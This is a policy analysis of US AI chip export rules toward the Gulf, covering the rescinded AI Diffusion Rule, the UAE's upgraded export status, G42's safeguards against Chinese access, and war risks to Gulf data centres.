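A week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a global policy that, despite its name, restricted exports. Officials described the aim as "responsible diffusion", and BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) cited the danger that advanced models would help people build weapons of mass destruction, mount cyberattacks and carry out mass surveillance.

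The rule divided countries into three groups, which commentators called tiers. The top tier included the United States and 18 other countries, among them Japan, Taiwan, South Korea and most of the large Western European countries. Companies from these countries could buy chips with few restrictions. The bottom tier included China, Russia, Iran and other countries under US arms embargoes, and US officials would presume that any application to export chips to them should be denied. Saudi Arabia and the UAE were in the middle tier with about 150 others, including India, Israel and Switzerland.

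The rule sets the middle tier's limits in total processing performance (TPP), a measure of how much calculation a chip can do (BIS 2025). The table converts these limits to H100s at the rate Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy used, about 15,800 TPP per H100.

| Who could receive chips in a middle-tier country | Limit | Rough equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| A single buyer placing small orders | 26.9 million TPP a year | 1,700 H100s |
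| All buyers without special approval, 2025–27 | 790 million TPP per country, or up to double with government assurances | 50,000 to 100,000 H100s |
| An approved local company | 633 million TPP in early 2025, rising to 5.064 billion in 2027 | 40,000 to 320,000 H100s |
| An approved company from the top tier | 7 percent of its AI computing power in any one such country, 25 percent across all of them | Depends on the company |

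American companies with this approval also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States. According to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, chips for approved companies did not count against the country's quota. The Gulf could therefore have received many hundreds of thousands of chips, as long as they were split among several companies.

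Approval came with many of the protections that supporters of control wanted. A company such as G42 would have needed an agreement between its government and Washington. It had to remove advanced Chinese chips and networking equipment, follow American limits on investment in Chinese technology, and prevent its chips from being used for censorship or unlawful surveillance. It had to show that it could tell whether chips had left the country, for example by timing their signals to nearby secure servers. It could run advanced models for customers but needed permission to train the most powerful ones. It also needed procedures to prevent the seizure of its chips, though it is unclear how any procedure could protect them from the Emirati state, since G42's chairman is the country's national security adviser.

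The rule also restricted exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models, but not of openly published models. It therefore controlled exports at the frontier while allowing fairly generous trade below it. The deals that followed were larger. If the UAE's proposed 500,000 chips a year were Nvidia GB200s, each worth about 2.5 H100s, G42's one-fifth share would have passed the 320,000 limit in its second year.

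### Why the Trump administration withdrew it

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration dropped the rule. In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), BIS said the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new requirements, and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status". AI developers and cloud providers had complained that it would push those countries towards Chinese equipment, though Anthropic publicly supported the rule.

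The diplomatic complaint was the strongest, since Washington had put Israel and Switzerland in the same category as some 150 other countries. CFR says that the middle-tier Gulf states were furious and that the administration dropped the rule partly to allow the large sales it announced there the same month. In its official statement, the administration did not explain why the risks the rule addressed had become acceptable.

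The 2023 licence requirement for chip sales to the Gulf remained after the rule was withdrawn, so Trump's officials could still decide each large sale and ask for something in return. In July 2025 the president signed an executive order, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, which made worldwide adoption of American AI an official goal. The administration was therefore promoting wide sales while keeping its leverage over Gulf buyers.

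BIS had promised a replacement for the rule. In July 2026 its head, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that there would not be one, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). BIS did not formally remove most of the rule, including the control on model weights, until 19 November 2026. The document that removed it also restricted remote access by Chinese companies and added licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand.

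## Four disputed questions and the evidence from the Gulf

On his Gulf tour in May 2025, President Trump attended the unveiling of a planned five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) called it the largest such deployment outside the United States. G42 leads the project, and its first gigawatt, Stargate UAE, will run on Nvidia chips.

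The chips arrived slowly. On 19 November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised exports of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s each to G42 and Humain. Humain had announced plans earlier that day to buy 600,000. It received at least some chips in December. By July 2026 only a "first batch" of unknown size had reached G42, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026).

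By then the region was at war, after the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 and Iran retaliated against the Gulf monarchies. On 10 July BIS moved the UAE from the export category it had resented to Country Group A:5, which includes long-standing American allies. The Federal Register published the rule four days later as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026).

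The new status does not open the UAE to every buyer. BIS kept the licence requirement for AI chips and exempted a list of recipients:

- Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or government contractors.
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries.
- G42 and its cloud subsidiary Core42, whose exemption expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise.

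Other companies can apply to join the list, and the commerce secretary has 30 days to decide. BIS also intends to look favourably on licence applications involving MGX, the Abu Dhabi investment firm.

Electricity supply, rather than the rule, limits how many chips G42 can buy before April. Just Security estimates that 35,000 chips fill a data centre of about 100 megawatts, or nearly three kilowatts per chip including cooling and other equipment. At that rate, the 500,000 chips a year first discussed for the UAE would need about 1.4 gigawatts of new capacity annually. They would fill Stargate UAE in under nine months and the whole campus in three and a half years. The November approval covered 7 percent of that annual number of chips.

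### Do chips buy lasting concessions?

The UAE's support in the Iran war is the best recent evidence that they might. BIS gave the country's "key role" in Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign, as one reason for the upgrade, and *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) described the UAE as increasingly important to Washington's strategy toward Iran. But Abu Dhabi had good reasons to help whether or not it got any chips. Iran was already the UAE's rival, and the German broadcaster DW reports that Iran made the UAE one of its key targets.

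The UAE helped in the war while most of its chips were still undelivered, and received licence-free access afterwards. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoun, approached the White House directly after the war began. It looks as though the UAE used the war to get chips at least as much as Washington used chips to get Emirati help.

G42 has made more specific concessions. After its break with Huawei, it agreed to build a monitoring system that would let US officials check whether anyone was using its Emirati data centres in breach of export rules. Jacob Helberg, a US under secretary of state, described the system to Congress in February 2026 as "unprecedented". G42 may now have to give up much more, because Emirati officials have reportedly promised that it will "become a U.S. company, mostly owned by U.S. investors". According to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then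 let Washington watch its data centres*, Bloomberg reported in September that there had been exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. Another option was to set up a new company in the United States. G42 had made no final decision and declined to comment on the talks.

An American majority shareholder might control G42, while a new American holding company could leave Sheikh Tahnoun in charge. BIS's rule does not define what counts as becoming a US company. If G42 misses the April deadline, it can still apply for approval like any other firm, so missing it may mean little more than filing a form and waiting a month. The deadline still preserves some American leverage, because it is hard to finance a campus of several gigawatts with only nine months of guaranteed access.

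Just Security found no visible concessions by the UAE on its relations with China or Russia in return for the July rule, and no new security commitments to the United States. A comparison with Saudi Arabia also weakens the case for leverage. Semafor's *Abu Dhabi’s G42 eyes chip options beyond Nvidia* described the UAE as going "all-in" on American chips, while Saudi Arabia kept warmer ties to Chinese firms. Yet in November 2025 Washington approved the same number of chips for both. The UAE got better terms only in July, and by then it had also helped in a war.

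The Trump family's business ties to the UAE complicate all of this. Four days before Trump's inauguration, a company linked to Sheikh Tahnoun agreed to pay about $500 million for 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company that Trump and his sons had founded with the family of Steve Witkoff, his Middle East envoy. Trump family entities reportedly received at least $187 million up front, according to Senate Banking Democrats' *American National Security for Sale*. G42's chief executive and its general counsel joined World Liberty's board. In May 2025 World Liberty announced that MGX would use World Liberty's dollar-linked token to invest $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance.

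The Democratic staff report lists ten later decisions that benefited the UAE, including the November chip approval, and raises the possibility of a "pay to play" scheme. The report is partisan, and the sequence of events does not prove that the money influenced any decision. Helberg rejected the suggestion, saying the United States wanted to export AI chips and the UAE had obtained nothing it could not otherwise have had. That is a reasonable defence against the charge of corruption, but it weakens the argument that the United States used the chips to win concessions, because if the UAE would have received them anyway, the United States was not bargaining very hard.

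The official bargain also included investment. The Commerce Department reportedly approved the November sales only after pressing the UAE to honour its pledges, which total $1.4 trillion. Gulf rulers wanted protection in return for such pledges. Shortly before the war, Steven Cook of the Council on Foreign Relations called AI "the mother of all insurance policies" in Semafor's *Gulf states bet on AI investment to secure US backing*. Gulf governments are now asking whether their alignment with Washington made them targets, according to CSIS's *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI*. If they decide it did, they will have less reason to keep their side of the bargain.

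The April deadline will test G42's promise if somebody publishes who holds the voting rights. A harder test of lasting influence would be whether the UAE turns down something valuable from China once it has received its chips and no longer needs a favour from Washington.

### Do safeguards stop Chinese access?

When the UAE deal took shape in May 2025, its critics worried about smuggling and remote access. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House China committee, asked for "verifiable guardrails" before any agreement went ahead, according to Fortune's *US mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (2025).

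Smuggling is a problem worldwide. The American Security Project, a Washington think tank, calls the networks "pervasive" and says the US government has found them very hard to combat. But this is weak evidence that chips will be smuggled out of Abu Dhabi's large data centres. It is much easier to hide a few servers in a shipment through a trading hub than to remove thousands from a guarded building when American partners know how many should be there. Small resellers in Dubai, which still need licences, may be a bigger risk than G42.

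G42's own record is more worrying. The *Financial Times* reported that US intelligence agencies under Biden had found that G42 provided American technology that China used to improve its missiles, and the Democratic staff report cites this allegation. Helberg told Congress that, to the best of his knowledge after thorough checks, G42 had since cut its ties to China. Both accounts can be true, since the allegation concerns the company's past, but they explain why critics want more than G42's assurances.

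BIS has closed one legal route for Chinese buyers. In May 2026 it confirmed that a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China needs a licence to receive advanced chips anywhere, including in the UAE, according to a legal analysis on Mondaq. US officials had worried that Chinese firms were buying servers through foreign subsidiaries. The July rule does not remove this requirement or the other restrictions on particular users and uses. *US Eases Export Controls for the UAE*, a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins, also says that the UAE's promotion "does not by itself free up AI chip exports".

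For the buyers on the list, though, the change is large. Washington had restricted remote access from China mainly through conditions in export licences, and Just Security points out that those restrictions disappear when a company no longer needs a licence. It adds that US officials will have less visibility and legal authority to protect model weights from theft. BIS expects the rule to save a total of $950 in paperwork by eliminating about 50 licence applications a year, each of which would have been a chance to impose conditions.

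Core42 disputes the critics' reading. Its chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, called some of the commentary "inaccurate", and the company said the change would strengthen AI security (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). This argument has some merit. G42 wants its exemption extended beyond April, so it has a strong incentive to avoid a scandal, and its monitoring system could show US officials things that an annual inspection would miss. Democratic staff object in their report that G42 would help define the standards others use to judge it.

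BIS's November rule on remote access addresses part of the objection the critics raised in July. But it applies only to sellers who know about the Chinese customers, and a shell company can hide those customers from both the seller and the data centre's operator. The rule will therefore be less reliable against well-disguised customers than against careless sellers.

Outsiders would learn more from G42's customer records than from further assurances by either side. The dispute would narrow quickly if US inspectors could trace who ultimately owns the largest users of G42's clusters, compare the records with actual chip use and publish their findings. A confirmed case of Chinese access would show that the safeguards had failed, but as long as the monitoring results stay private, the lack of a confirmed case is little evidence that they have worked.

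### Would China supply the Gulf if Washington refused?

After the Biden administration restricted Nvidia's best chips in late 2023, China did try to fill the gap. Chinese companies offered the Gulf AI platforms with few or no limits on their use, according to ECFR's *Trump's AI thaw*. The restrictions halted or delayed major projects and frustrated Gulf policymakers. The American Security Project concludes that the controls ceded influence over AI in the Middle East to China.

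However, a platform is not the same as a large supply of chips. G42 waited about two years for American approvals, and during that time it was removing Huawei equipment rather than ordering more. ECFR says Gulf policymakers preferred American technology. If China had been able to offer a comparable cluster, this would have been a good time to do so. The episode suggests that Washington could delay a Gulf buyer for a year or two without losing it to China, at least while Chinese factories could not meet demand at home.

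It is less clear that this would work again. Gulf companies are becoming more interested in using existing AI than in training the most advanced models. Saudi officials had begun to emphasise applications even before the war, and Just Security's examples of recent deals include industrial AI for Aramco and banking tools from G42. That makes a Chinese supplier more plausible. Humain plans 1.9 gigawatts of capacity by 2030 and 6 gigawatts by 2034, and would not need the best available processors for all of that capacity.

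China might also decide not to sell. TNW reports that Beijing has been considering export controls on its own models and chips. Every advanced chip that Huawei sent to Riyadh would be one that a Chinese AI company could not use. American opponents of Gulf sales made the same argument about Nvidia's chips in 2025.

Gulf investors are also putting money into Europe. MGX has increased its commitment to a data centre near Paris with the French AI company Mistral, and Aramco has invested in the French quantum computing company Pasqal. According to Just Security, these investments suggest that Gulf states want options outside the American and Chinese systems. If Washington refused to sell them chips, Gulf states might therefore invest in Europe before ordering from Huawei, though a French data centre would probably still run on American chips.

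Saudi Arabia is the country to watch, because it has no exemption like the UAE's and has kept its ties to China. According to *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026), Humain and Nvidia announced plans in October 2026 for around 27,000 processors and up to 84 megawatts, starting that quarter, with larger deployments from mid-2027. That is far below the 600,000 chips Humain had announced a year earlier. Members of Congress are trying to attach new chip controls to the annual defence bill. If Washington blocked or delayed the 2027 shipments and Huawei then delivered tens of thousands of capable chips to Riyadh on a firm schedule, advocates of diffusion would have proof. A memorandum of understanding or a new Chinese chatbot would not be enough evidence.

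### Is the Gulf a safe place for compute?

The war has made attacks on Gulf data centres a practical risk rather than a theoretical one. In March 2026, drone strikes on Amazon's data centres in the UAE and Bahrain caused major disruption to cloud services. QOSHE's *Cheap Drones Complicate the Gulf's AI Boom* (2026) reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guards then published a list of 29 technology targets in Bahrain, Qatar and the UAE, including sites linked to Microsoft, Google and Nvidia. The Guards also threatened Stargate UAE in a video. In July, after a ceasefire collapsed, Iranian missiles hit Amazon's data centres in Bahrain again. Just Security reported that month that Amazon's servers in Bahrain and the UAE had been offline since March.

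The region's defenders can fairly point out that the March strikes affected only three of the Gulf's 233 data centres, according to MEPEI's *Navigating AI in the Gulf*, and that operators rerouted work to other sites. Soliman (2026) argued in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* that Iran had tried and failed to make investors hesitate. Satellite images suggest that construction of Stargate UAE has continued.

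But the number of buildings is a poor measure of the risk to AI. A company can keep copies of a bank's records in several countries and switch between them after an attack, but it cannot do this with a cluster of hundreds of thousands of chips training one model together. The Abu Dhabi campus would put as much capacity in one place as fifty 100-megawatt data centres. Winter-Levy expects attacks on data centres to become more common.

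The financial risk is easier to estimate. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) used a model of data centre costs to compare ten countries. Two of the Just Security article's co-authors had helped to build that model, so the article's cost figures do not independently confirm the paper's. In the model, a 100-megawatt data centre in the United States is worth about $10 billion over twelve years. Speed affects that value most. A one-year delay costs an American project roughly $550 million, more than doubling its electricity price would.

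Before the war the UAE ranked first, because a typical project there took about 22 months, compared with 24 in the United States. GovAI's *Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?* found that total costs in the two countries were similar, without counting differences in how quickly large sites could connect to the grid. Together the two studies suggest that the UAE's main commercial attraction was speed, which war tends to reduce. Phillips-Robins and colleagues tested two scenarios:

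| UAE scenario | Construction delay | Rise in non-IT construction costs | Annual war insurance | Economic return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No war | None | None | None | First of ten countries |
| Short war | 6 months | 10 percent | 0.5 percent of capital spending | 1.7 percent below the US |
| Long war | 12 months | 20 percent | 1 percent of capital spending | 7.8 percent below the US, in sixth place |

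A gap of 1.7 percent would not put off a company that could not find enough power at home, but a gap of 7.8 percent might. Phillips-Robins and colleagues call the estimates "highly uncertain", and the insurance assumptions look low. They cite one estimate that the price of war cover in the Gulf had risen nineteenfold, to $5 million for $100 million of cover. If that is an annual price, a premium of 0.5 percent of capital spending would insure only about a tenth of the data centre. The scenarios also leave out the revenue an operator would lose if a strike closed a site for months.

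Staff are another weak point. Only about 15 percent of the UAE's AI specialists studied in the country, compared with more than 90 percent in Israel, according to a workforce report that Just Security cites. Specialists who came for a job can leave when the country comes under missile attack. Energy prices have also become less predictable. TNW reported that Brent crude rose from about $72 a barrel to nearly $120 and warned that cheap power was no longer guaranteed even in energy-rich states.

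But the Gulf still has most of what first attracted investors. The Baker Institute (2026) lists committed leaders, vast capital reserves and plentiful low-cost electricity among the region's advantages. These may be enough to justify ordinary cloud services with backups elsewhere, but they are a weaker argument for putting a large share of the world's most advanced AI training within range of Iranian drones.

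What insurers and builders do will probably show more clearly than government statements whether the Gulf is safe for data centers, because governments have reasons to sound confident. It would be a good sign if Amazon reopened its damaged sites, Stargate UAE kept to its construction schedule, and private insurers covered a gigawatt campus at close to pre-war prices. Operators that will build there only if a government covers the war risk do not think the region is safe.
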